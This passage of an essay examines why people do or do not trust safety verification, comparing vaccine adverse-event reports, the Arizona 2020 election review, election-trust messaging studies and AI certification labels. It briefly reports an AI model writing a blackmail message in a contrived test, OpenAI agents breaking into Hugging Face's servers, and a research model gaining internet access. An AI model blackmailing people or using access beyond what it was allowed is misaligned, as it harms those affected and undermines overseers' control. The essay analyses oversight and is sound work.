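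A VAERS report doesn't establish whether the vaccine caused the reported problem, whereas the model clearly did write the blackmail message. A hurried reader is more likely to misjudge how often this would happen, by taking the 84% rate from one contrived scenario as a guide to everyday use. Because the card gave a rate, it is more like the summary in the Scherer experiment than the individual reports, but newspapers mostly retold the blackmail story.

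If the Scherer result carries over, transcripts of bad behavior will lower trust even among readers who understand that the scenario was artificial. This is a problem for the suggestion that evaluators draw test scenarios at random and publish every transcript. The full transcripts would be better evidence than a summary, but they might still leave the public more frightened than the evidence warrants.

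Reports of harm to chatbot users also raise the problem of coincidence. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot every week and die by suicide at about the worldwide rate, 9 per 100,000 a year. About 870 of them would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some families would later find distressing chatbot conversations on the person's phone. A chatbot may well have contributed to some of these deaths, but a list of cases can't show how many. To find out, researchers would need something like the Vaccine Safety Datalink, with records of users and of similar people who don't use the product. The developer holds most of the necessary figures, much as vaccine makers hold the batch sizes.

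By contrast, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the harm was real and the cause was known, so readers who became more worried about OpenAI's controls were responding sensibly.

No widely known experiment has measured how reading an alarming passage from a system card or an incident report affects the public's trust. Polls on AI safety measure opinions about companies, leaders and rules. Predictions about system cards therefore rest on the vaccine research. One important difference is that the authorities were right to call the vaccine in the Scherer experiment safe, while nobody can yet say with confidence that the most capable AI models are safe.

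### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it now trains such models with no live internet connection and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

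Nearly everyone who knew about the Johnson & Johnson pause considered it responsible, but the public may not react the same way to OpenAI's. Regulators imposed the Johnson & Johnson pause, examined the evidence and ended it, whereas OpenAI did all three itself. Nobody outside the company filled the role of the European Medicines Agency, so people who doubted OpenAI had only its own word that the problem was fixed.

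OpenAI also has a less trusting audience than CDC had. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none. If these groups reacted to a developer's pause the way people who did and did not trust CDC reacted to the vaccine pause, about 26% of the public would trust the developer's safety system more and 42% would trust it less. After the vaccine pause, more people gained trust than lost it. This comparison is only an illustration, because distrusting executives differs from distrusting a health agency, and no well-known poll tracked trust in OpenAI before and after either pause.

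### The case for publishing anyway

A developer could see this evidence as a reason not to publish. Individual reports frighten people, openly disclosing a drawback puts some of them off, and those who already distrust the company may treat any admission as confirmation that they were right.

Withholding bad news also does harm. In the experiments by Petersen and colleagues, vague reassurance failed to achieve its immediate purpose and left people more suspicious. Good results also count for less once readers suspect that the developer has left out the bad ones. The chief purpose of publishing safety reports, though, is to find dangers. Ten reports about RotaShield led to an investigation that protected other babies, whatever the reports did to the reputation of vaccines. Outside researchers can investigate AI in the same way only if they can see what has gone wrong.

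The case for openness is probably stronger for AI than for vaccines. When a frightened parent refuses a good vaccine, a child may go unprotected against cancer. Someone who reads a system card and decides not to let an AI agent handle their email usually loses only some convenience. If the model is unsafe, they have made a good decision, and an honest report should lower their trust.

The strongest objection to publishing raw safety reports is that it can penalize developers for being thorough. A developer that looks hard for bad behavior and reports all of it will seem more dangerous than a rival that hardly looks, just as a large batch of vaccine seems more dangerous than a small one because more doses lead to more reports of harm. If readers punish the developer for its candor, its next system card may contain fewer findings. Regulators could reduce this penalty by requiring every developer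 to run the same tests and report the same kinds of incident, along with the number of runs or sessions in which each could have occurred.

Until then, a developer can at least put the figures before the stories. The card could start with how often the behavior occurred, under what conditions, how often anything similar has appeared in ordinary use, and what the company did about it, and then link to the full transcripts. The Scherer experiment gives some support to this order, since the summary alone did not reduce trust. But a company can also use its own summary to play down bad results, as Simula found in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Readers would have more reason to rely on the summary if an outside evaluator wrote it and the transcripts were available to check.

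## When belief follows party and group

Even if an outside evaluator summarizes the results and publishes the full record, some people may reject results that favor the other political party. In 2021, Arizona Republicans commissioned a review of an election their candidate had lost and chose the reviewers. The recount confirmed the loss, but most Republicans came to think the review had found fraud, or probably had.

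### The Maricopa County review

Joe Biden won Arizona in November 2020 by about 10,500 votes, thanks to his lead in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. Donald Trump insisted the election was stolen. By the following spring, officials had compared a sample of ballots with the machine count and found no discrepancies. Two federally certified laboratories had also examined the counting machines and found no malicious software or internet connection, according to Maricopa County's *Correcting the Record* (2022). Fourteen legal complaints alleged fraud or tampering in the county, and none succeeded.

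Republicans in the state senate wanted another check, so Senate President Karen Fann and Senator Warren Petersen subpoenaed the ballots and machines, and the senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida cybersecurity firm, to lead the review. Michigan Public's *The Discredited GOP Election Review In Arizona's Largest County* (2021) reported that the firm had no experience with elections, that its chief executive had embraced conspiracy theories about election fraud, and that prominent Trump supporters had contributed millions of dollars to the review. The county's elected supervisors, most of them Republicans, refused to help the contractors.

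The review began in April 2021 in a Phoenix arena. Workers counted ballots passing on turntables and examined the paper for bamboo fibers because of a rumor that someone had flown in fake ballots from Asia. One of the counters was a former Republican legislator whose own name was on the ballots. Barry Burden, a political scientist, and Trey Grayson, a former Republican secretary of state of Kentucky, assessed the work while it was under way. Their *Report on the Cyber Ninjas Review* (2021) criticized its contracts, partiality, inconsistent procedures and weak security, and said that its counting process had an unacceptable level of error built in. Cyber Ninjas said the review involved more than 1,500 people and 100,000 hours of work.

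On 24 September the contractors presented their results. Their hand count of nearly 2.1 million ballots gave Biden 99 more votes than the official count and Trump 261 fewer. The executive summary of Cyber Ninjas' *Maricopa County Forensic Election Audit* (2021) reports "no substantial differences" between the two counts. It also lists alleged irregularities, including 27,807 ballots from people who had supposedly moved before the election and 284,412 ballot images that were corrupt or missing, and recommends that the state's attorney general consider an investigation. Trump claimed vindication the same day.

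Many of the allegations were weaker than they sounded. The Brennan Center's *Partisan Arizona Election 'Audit' Was Flawed from the Start* (2021) cited a section headed "More Ballots Returned by Voter Than Received", in which even Cyber Ninjas assumed that none of the extra ballots had been counted twice. In January 2022, Maricopa County published its own analysis of 76 claims by the contractors and judged 22 misleading, 41 inaccurate and 13 false. Cyber Ninjas had questioned 53,304 ballots, but the county found possible problems with only 87. The county was defending its own work, which is a reason for some caution, but anyone can check that Trump would still have lost the state by more than 10,000 votes even if all 87 were invalid votes for Biden.

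The dispute was still active in March 2026, when the FBI subpoenaed the Arizona Senate's records of the review for a federal grand jury's criminal investigation (Hupka, 2026, *FBI subpoenas 2020 election records from Maricopa County, Arizona*).

### What Monmouth found

Six weeks after the contractors presented their results, the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2021) asked 811 American adults what the review had found. Interviewers asked unsure respondents to guess.

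| What the review found | Said so | Unsure, but guessed so |
|---|---|---|
| Biden won Arizona fairly (all adults) | 36% | 21% |
| Significant evidence of voter fraud (all adults) | 13% | 16% |
| Significant evidence of voter fraud (Republicans) | 32% | 30% |

Some of the Republicans who said the review had found fraud may have been describing the part of the report they had heard about. Someone who knew only of the 27,807 voters who had supposedly moved could honestly give that answer. A recount also can't show whether the voters were eligible. A person who thinks ineligible people voted can accept every number in the recount and still believe Biden won by fraud.

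Monmouth also asked whether Biden had won the whole election fairly or only because of fraud. In each of five polls from November 2020 to November 2021, 32% of Americans said he won only because of fraud. Only the last of these polls came after the report. Each poll surveyed about 800 people, so a change of four points could easily have gone undetected, and people changing their minds in opposite directions could have canceled each other out.

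We also can't tell from the trend what effect the review had, because nobody knows how many people would have believed in fraud without it. The review may have sustained a belief that would otherwise have faded over the year, or limited one that would have spread. Monmouth concluded that the review did more to reinforce the belief than to dispel it. The flat trend doesn't support that conclusion, though the answers about what the review found give it some support.

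The result should have been fairly persuasive to a doubter who reasoned according to the earlier model of honest and dishonest verifiers. Suppose a dishonest reviewer would always have reported that Trump really won, and an honest one would have made errors at the rates used before. A doubter who saw a 5% chance that officials had counted the ballots correctly would then raise it to 33% after a report that Biden won. But few Republicans seem to have treated the report as an admission against the reviewers' own interests.

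### Four explanations

One explanation is *identity-protective reasoning*, a term associated with the Yale law professor Dan Kahan. People may judge evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with a group they value. One person's opinion about a national election has almost no effect on the country, but that person can lose friends if their group rejects it.

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed Americans a fictional scientist with excellent credentials. When the scientist said that climate change was a serious danger, nearly nine in ten people with egalitarian, communal values accepted the scientist as an expert, but only about a quarter of people with hierarchical, individualist values did. When the same scientist played down the danger, the second group was much more accepting than the first. People could likewise accept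 or reject a well-qualified AI safety evaluator depending on whether the evaluator's findings fit their values.

This result does not prove that people were protecting an identity, because someone who is already sure of an answer can reasonably doubt an expert who contradicts it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Participants had to work out from a table of figures whether a skin cream had worked, or whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, but on the gun ban their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate people were the most divided over the gun ban. A replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) also found political bias, but no good evidence that it was greater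 in more numerate people.

People may also take their cues from political leaders. A Trump supporter who heard only Trump's claim of vindication would have concluded that the review had found fraud. In *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, Clayton and colleagues (2021) showed Americans some of Trump's tweets attacking the coming election. The tweets lowered trust in elections among people who approved of his performance as president.

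Others may never have heard the finding. Nearly half of the Republicans who gave a fraud answer in the Monmouth poll were guessing. If they guessed from what they already believed about the election, we can learn little from their answers about how they would treat the evidence.

Finally, people may have *reasonably distrusted the source*. Cyber Ninjas was inexperienced and partisan, and experts from both parties had criticized its methods. That would be a good reason to ignore the review, but not to believe it had found fraud.

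These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What doubters would do if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Identity-protective reasoning | Resist the finding even after reading it, more than their earlier beliefs can explain |
| Cues from leaders | Accept the finding if Trump accepted it |
| Never heard the finding | Report the finding correctly once told, and perhaps change their minds |
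| Reasonable distrust of the source | Accept the same finding from a better reviewer, and discount a fraud finding from this one |

A survey experiment could test these predictions. Researchers would first ask Republicans how likely it was that Biden had won fairly. They would then show one random group only the recount totals, a second group the totals with a statement from Trump accepting them, and a third group the same totals from a reviewer with a better reputation. A control group would see nothing. Everyone would then say what the review had found and who had really won. If the totals alone corrected people's answers about the review but left their belief in fraud unchanged, ignorance of the totals could explain mistakes about the review but not the belief in fraud.

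Some respondents might also say there was fraud to show loyalty, without believing it. Researchers can check for this by paying people for correct answers or by giving them another way to express their anger. Graham and Yair (2023) tried several such methods in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* and concluded that most people who said the election was stolen meant it.

### New leaders at the vaccine agencies

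If people trust a safety system for its methods, a change of leadership alone should not affect their trust. US vaccine policy has provided a test of this since February 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, became health secretary.

In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the expert committee that advises the CDC on vaccination. Several of the replacements had criticized vaccines. In August the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, who then told senators that Kennedy had demanded that she promise in advance to approve the committee's recommendations. Kennedy denied this. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating all children against, from 17 to 11. In March a federal judge put on hold these cuts and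 most of Kennedy's appointments to the committee.

The new leaders also changed what the government said about vaccine safety, though the public database they were interpreting, VAERS, still worked as before. Around the time the CDC revised its position on autism, Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine division, told staff that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children whose deaths were reported to VAERS. He did not publish the evidence for each case.

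In polls by KFF, a health research organization, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the CDC for vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 47% in January 2026. Among Democrats it fell from more than 80% to 55%. Among Republicans it rose to about half in the months after Kennedy took office, but by January 2026 it was back to 43%, close to its 2023 level.

Republicans' trust in the agency rose only slightly and briefly as Democrats' trust fell, which suggests that people cared about more than which party was in charge. Many Republicans may have come to distrust the agency itself. The Democrats' loss of trust is harder to interpret because the methods changed along with the leaders. Medical associations complained that the new committee had abandoned the usual careful review of evidence, and a Democrat could have lost trust for that reason alone. Separating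 the effect of party from the effect of methods would require new leaders who kept the old methods.

### How far the parties differ on AI

On most questions about AI safety, Democrats and Republicans are closer than on other political issues. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that people in both parties worry about AI and that few people think either party would handle it better. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans support mandatory safety tests before release. Those figures come from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety measures.

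The parties differ more when a question mentions the government. In another of the institute's polls, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, majorities of both parties (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans) said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

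The partisan gap is far larger when a question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey that asked whether Kamala Harris, the defeated Democratic candidate, would have handled eight issues better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but nearly three times the 24-point gap in the same survey on whether the government had done too little.

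Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the clearest sign that trust follows the party in power. It compares answers to the same question in 2024, when Biden was president, and in February 2026, under his successor. The later survey had 5,119 respondents (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
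|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

After Trump returned to office, distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. As with the vaccine agencies, the party that lost power lost more trust than the other party gained. Some Democrats may have been reacting to Trump's policies on AI, which differ from Biden's, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of party loyalty either. The parties' views of AI companies were also almost identical in 2024, but by 2026 they were 12 points apart.

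### Mixed signals from Republican leaders

Republican voters have had no consistent position on AI to follow. On 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the accord with six AI companies, and in October he announced a government task force on AI. In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

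Other Republicans openly disagree with the White House. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws. It also quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as saying that Republican voters were "by and large" not persuaded that having no regulation was best.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has given Republicans a reason to distrust safety checks themselves. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself, which is broader than capturing a single verifier. For instance, the industry might support rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

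The charge deserves an answer, because established companies in many industries have used safety rules to keep out competitors. Many people in Verasight's June survey already suspected AI companies' motives for proposing rules. Amodei's plan would be easier to judge with estimates of its cost to smaller developers and a clear statement of who would choose the evaluators. An outside test could be accurate even if the plan favored Anthropic. But if Republican voters adopt Sacks's view, some may dismiss a favorable result as part of a corporate scheme, however well the evaluators did their work.

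### A verifier with a party label

A verifier can become associated with a party without trying to. The government's AI testing center gets new bosses when a new president takes office, so Democrats may discount its findings now, as Republicans might under a Democratic president. Republicans could also discount the findings of an evaluator funded by donors who favor strict AI laws. Outside contractors in general may also have become associated with a party, since Democrats in the experiment by Jaffe and colleagues trusted contractors less, possibly because of reviews like Arizona's.

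No neutral body is an obvious choice to take over AI oversight. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

The earlier model can illustrate how much less a verifier persuades people who associate it with the other party. Suppose one party's supporters think there is a 90% chance that a verifier is honest, while the other party's supporters put it at 30%. Everyone starts out 30% sure that an AI system is safe. If the verifier reports that the system passed the same test as before, belief that it is safe rises to 68% in the party that trusts the verifier but only to 37% in the other. If a second verifier, for which the two parties' levels of trust are reversed, also reports a pass, belief rises to about 74% in both parties, provided that the two verifiers would not make the same mistake.

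The Arizona recount is a reason to doubt that people would respond so neatly. Republicans had a verifier from their own side, Cyber Ninjas, and its recount agreed with the county's, but most of them still did not think Biden had won fairly. Part of the trouble was that Cyber Ninjas published the recount alongside a long list of accusations, so Trump could claim that the same report vindicated him. Two opposed AI evaluators could make such claims harder by agreeing on the test and the pass mark beforehand, then signing a single statement of the result.

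## Whether explaining the checks changes minds

Some of the Republicans who misreported the Arizona review's findings had probably never heard them. If ignorance is part of the problem, telling people how a check works should help. In surveys, people who see such an explanation usually trust elections more afterward, but the gain fades. A large campaign that sent explanations to skeptical voters in Houston mostly failed to raise their trust.

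### Thirty seconds from an election official

Americans know little about how officials protect elections. In one survey on the 2022 midterms, only 15% knew that officials verify signatures and 41% knew that they test voting machines for accuracy. Most respondents said they would be more confident if they knew about these steps. Officials in several states have made short videos to explain them.

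*Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested ten videos, most of them made by election officials, on 8,338 people just after the midterms. Participants in Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Los Angeles County watched either a car commercial or a video about their own state or county, and rated their trust before and after on a four-point scale. The videos raised trust in their own state's elections by 0.12 points on average, equivalent to one viewer in eight moving up a point. The gain was 0.07 points in Los Angeles County and 0.21 in Texas. The average gain was about a fifth of the gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans.

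In a second experiment, people across the country watched a video from Virginia or Maricopa County, Arizona. The videos raised trust in other states' elections but had no clear effect on trust in elections in the viewers' own state. If participants had been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, trust in both would probably have risen. Republicans responded about as much as Democrats, and people who started with little trust responded too.

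The Maricopa County video explained specific safeguards, while the Virginia video appealed to patriotism and contained little about how elections work. The factual video may have done more to reduce belief in fraud, but the two raised trust about equally. So a video can apparently raise trust without giving viewers much reason for it. An AI company could use a well-made video to win trust that its weak evaluation doesn't justify.

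More detail doesn't always help. In a test for Contra Costa County, California, Boudreau and colleagues compared a video that stressed four checks on each vote with one that quickly listed 48 safeguards. The four-check video raised trust in the county's elections by 0.17 points, and the longer list raised it by only 0.08. Three still images had no detectable effect. An AI evaluator might likewise persuade more people by explaining a few important tests than by listing every test in a long system card.

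### Facts, warnings and judges from one's own side

*Prebunking* means giving people accurate information before they encounter a false claim, often with a warning that someone may try to mislead them. John Carey and colleagues tested it in the United States and Brazil, where presidents who lost elections had claimed fraud. Some participants read about election safeguards such as voting machine tests, along with a warning about false claims. Others read about credible people who had accepted the disputed result, including Republican judges and officials in the American version, and a control group read neither.

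Both approaches changed some minds in the United States, according to Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts*. In the control group, 33% of Republicans said Biden was the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 39% of Republicans who read about safeguards and 44% of those who read about the judges and officials. In Brazil, the facts about safeguards seemed to work better than the credible sources.

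The American result is more encouraging than that of the Arizona review, perhaps because these participants read a clear acceptance of Biden's win without a list of accusations.

The researchers then tested the facts with and without the warning on 2,000 of the American participants. Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* reported that belief in false statements was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% among people who got the facts with the warning, and 10.6% among those who got them without it. Only the version without the warning raised confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud. The researchers concluded that the new information mattered more than the framing. A developer that began its safety explanation by warning people about its critics might therefore gain nothing, and would probably make skeptics more suspicious.

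The information about safeguards used in the American experiment came from a web page run by a federal cybersecurity agency. The Trump administration has since removed the page, which shows that public explanations depend on officials' willingness to keep providing them.

### One week later, and two

Most of these surveys measured trust within minutes of the message. In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues measured trust again in the same people a week later. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned each participant to watch a federal video about election security, a video of Trump alleging fraud, the security video followed by Trump's, or an unrelated video.

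At first, the security video raised trust and Trump's video lowered it. Even people who watched both ended up more trusting than before. A week later, the researchers found no evidence of an effect in any group, including those shown Trump's video. But outside the study, people were likely to hear fraud claims again, and perhaps less likely to see another video about election security.

A much longer lesson had more lasting effects. For *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the 2024 election. Earlier attempts to correct Republicans' beliefs had mostly failed. In one, people accepted corrections of specific claims about an Arizona governor's race but kept their broader beliefs about fraud.

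Half of the participants worked through about 24 short lessons on subjects such as noncitizen voting and ballot custody. The lessons corrected false claims from both parties, and participants could take notes or ask an AI tutor questions. The rest studied the branches of government in the same format. Participants earned $8.85 on average, partly for correct quiz answers, but nobody earned more for changing their beliefs.

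The table shows how much more the election lessons raised confidence than the government lessons did, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. "Initial skeptics" are people whose confidence started below the middle of the scale.

| Measure of confidence | Right after the lessons | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| US elections in general, all participants | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| US elections in general, initial skeptics | 14.7 | 4.5 |
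| The 2020 election, all participants | 10.9 | 3.4 |
| The 2020 election, initial skeptics | 15.2 | 5.1 |

About a third of the effect remained two weeks later, after a Trump victory. The true share may be slightly higher, because the researchers assumed that anyone who didn't return for the second survey had gone back to their original view. The lessons also raised confidence in the coming 2024 election, though they never mentioned it, while the effects of the short videos were mostly limited to the places they described. People who did better on the final quiz gained more confidence, but only if they had studied elections. This suggests that they were responding to what they learned, though better students may also have been more open to persuasion from the start.

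These Republicans changed their minds about a question that had become part of their party's identity, which suggests that facts can persuade committed partisans. But they had volunteered for a long, paid lesson, and Stagnaro and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more receptive than the average Republican voter.

The two studies also don't necessarily disagree about fading. If a third of a 0.12-point gain from a short video lasted, only 0.04 points would remain, and most surveys would be too small to distinguish that from zero.

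### The Houston campaign

Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues wrote in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* (2023) that researchers knew little about the real-world effects of messages meant to build trust in elections. Field tests of prebunking are also scarce, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. The statement describes a YouTube study in which short videos helped users recognize manipulative techniques, but recognizing manipulation is different from trusting an institution.

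Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* summarizes a much larger field experiment, analyzed by Thad Kousser and colleagues, in the Houston area during the 2024 presidential campaign. A machine learning model identified about 148,000 conservative voters who were likely to doubt elections. From late September until the last days before the vote, a random half of them received online videos, text messages, cable television spots, display ads and postcards about how Texas officials enforce election law. The researchers tracked turnout for all the voters and surveyed about 6,400 of them a month after the messages began.

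The campaign did not raise turnout or general confidence in elections, and it did not lower people's estimates of how often noncitizens vote. It may have slightly raised trust in voting by mail, but when several measures are tested, one can rise by chance. Kousser had also worked on the favorable studies by Gaudette and colleagues and Boudreau and colleagues, so it is hard to attribute the result to a researcher who expected such messages to fail.

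The turnout result is weak evidence about trust. The videos in the survey experiments raised trust without making people more likely to say they would vote. *Can addressing integrity concerns about mail balloting increase turnout?* (Biggers, Elder and colleagues, 2023) describes a mailing to California voters about ballot protections, which had no measurable effect on turnout either. Trust and turnout can also move in opposite directions. In *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, Cao and Athey (2024) found that a field campaign about bipartisan oversight raised trust by 5 percentage points but reduced turnout by 1.4 points. Their study also shows that a message can raise trust outside a survey.

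### Why the same message can work in a survey and fail in Houston

Attention is probably a large part of the answer. In the surveys by Gaudette and colleagues, participants were paid to watch a video, and the researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check. Around nine in ten could answer a question about the video. Houston voters, by contrast, could delete the text message, skip the video and throw away the postcard.

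Timing seems less important. The Houston survey took place a month after the campaign started, long enough for the effect of the first messages to fade. But the campaign was still running, so some voters had probably received another message in the days before the survey.

The Houston campaign also targeted skeptics, while most surveys include many people who already trust elections. Yet skeptics responded to the short videos, and in the experiment with long lessons they gained more than others. Whether skeptics have agreed to take part may matter more. Even in Houston, the trust results came from about 4% of the targeted voters, and people who answer surveys can differ from those who don't.

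Houston voters also heard many competing messages. Nathan Walter, a communications scholar at Northwestern University, told Scientific American that one protein shake doesn't make up for a lot of cheeseburgers. The experiment that paired a security video with Trump's allegations tested one message against one reply, but a presidential campaign can produce hundreds. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analyzed 49 field experiments of campaign persuasion. Early messages often seemed to persuade people, but the effect faded before election day, and the same messages usually didn't work when delivered close to the vote. Campaigns had more success in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters couldn't rely on a party label.

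AI safety may currently be more like a ballot measure, since the parties differ less on it than on most subjects. If so, explaining AI testing might work better now than after party leaders take firm positions. None of the experiments described here tests that.

### What the Houston result can rule out

The Houston trial measured the average effect of sending people messages. That average depends on how many people took the messages in and how much those people changed their minds.

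Suppose a message raises trust by 0.12 points among people who take it in, as the officials' videos did, and has no effect on anyone else. Suppose the survey compares 3,200 people who were sent messages with 3,200 who were not, and that answers have a standard deviation of one point. The last column below gives the chance that the survey would find a statistically significant difference.

| Share who take the message in | Average effect on everyone sent it | Chance of detecting it |
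|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 points | Over 99% |
| 50% | 0.06 points | 67% |
| 20% | 0.024 points | 16% |
| 10% | 0.012 points | 8% |

With these invented figures, the survey would almost certainly detect the effect if everyone paid attention, but would usually miss it if only one in five did. The lack of an observed gain in Houston therefore can't show whether skeptics considered the explanation and rejected it or hardly noticed it. It does make a large average gain unlikely, at least among people like those who answered the survey.

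An election office deciding whether to pay for a campaign needs to know the average effect, because it pays to send messages whether or not anyone reads them. The Houston result should discourage that spending. The long lessons are more useful for learning whether skeptics can be persuaded at all, because participants had to engage with the facts. Researchers could link the two kinds of evidence by paying a random group of skeptics to watch the campaign's videos while another group received the videos in the ordinary way. Comparing people who remembered the ads with people who didn't would be less reliable, because people who already trust officials may be more likely to notice the ads.

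### Labels on AI systems

The evidence on AI is much thinner. A few researchers have studied certificates and labels, which reduce the explanation to a symbol or a few figures. None of the three studies below tested a label on a frontier model.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about a certification label for AI. The label increased people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that the label could ease concerns about privacy and data protection more readily than concerns about how well a system performs. This is a poor sign for safety labels, because skeptics mainly want to know how an AI model will behave.

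In an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, putting a seal on an AI system did not increase trust overall, but it did among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports one possible reason for the mixed results. Labels may work best for systems that people already find moderately trustworthy, and do little for systems they strongly trust or distrust. If so, a safety label would mainly influence people who are undecided about a system.

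Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers, engineers and researchers. The researchers showed them labels for two small image-recognition models. The labels were designed like the energy labels on European appliances and summarized performance and energy use, not protection against catastrophic harm. Trust depended mostly on how usable the label was and whether the organization behind it was credible, but participants disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. Five participants had previously worked with at least one of the researchers. Interviews like these can help researchers design a label, but they can't show how the public would respond to it.

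Labels can also work less well outside the laboratory. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* reports that reliability ratings on news sites did little on average to improve what people read and did not reduce their misperceptions.

AI companies would find it harder than election officials to persuade the public, because people trust their leaders less. In the national survey by Gaudette and colleagues, half of respondents chose state and local election officials as a source they trusted on the fairness of elections, more than chose any other source.

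All the election messages defended checks that were basically sound, so more trust was usually a good result. AI evaluations may not be sound, so more trust in them isn't necessarily good. A useful experiment would give some people an accurate description of a strong evaluation, run by outside testers who published their evidence, and others an accurate description of a weak one, run by a developer that chose which results to release. Half of each group would also get a plain explanation of what makes an evaluation reliable. If the explanation worked, it would raise trust in the strong evaluation and lower trust in the weak one. The researchers would then need to survey everyone again a month later, and repeat the experiment with people who saw the material in their ordinary news feeds and could scroll past it.

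## Features that make a check more believable

Explaining a check clearly won't reassure skeptics if the developer chose the verifier, the tests and the parts of the report the public may read. To reassure them, the developer would have to change the check itself. Skeptics could help choose the verifier or the tests, and opponents could watch the work. The two sides could agree in advance on what counts as a pass. The verifier could publish without the developer's permission, failures could have public consequences, and a verifier who gave false assurance could be penalized.

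Research on elections, auditing and psychology offers some evidence on these features, though more of it concerns whether checks are accurate than whether people believe them. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these features makes the public more likely to believe an evaluation of a frontier AI model.

### Verifiers the skeptics chose

People who distrust a developer have less reason to discount a favorable report if they chose the verifier themselves. Psychologists have similarly found that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal was about as persuasive as a prosecutor when arguing for tougher courts, but persuaded nobody when arguing for weaker ones. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2017) tested corrections of the false rumor that President Obama's health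 law would create "death panels" to decide who received care. The correction worked best when it came from a Republican politician, who had no political reason to defend the law.

In international arbitration, each side usually appoints one of three arbitrators. Puig and Strezhnev (2017) showed in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* that arbitrators tend to favor the side that appointed them. A verifier appointed by critics might likewise lean toward a failing report, and the developer would call such a report biased. But because of that lean, the critics would find it hard to dismiss a pass from the same verifier.

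Skeptics can also choose a poor evaluator, as Arizona's Republican senators did when they hired Cyber Ninjas. Critics of an AI company could avoid this by choosing from a list of evaluators with proven ability.

### Rivals who watch each other

Skeptics who can't choose the verifier may still be able to send observers. American election offices commonly let both parties observe the count, and Cao and Athey found that a message about this shared oversight raised trust but reduced turnout. In the two weeks before the 2022 midterm elections, they recruited about 14,000 registered voters by email for an online survey. Half took a short quiz about who makes decisions in elections, with a chance to win a $20 gift card, and then read about bipartisan oversight, including that neither party could change an outcome alone. The other half read only general information about the midterms.

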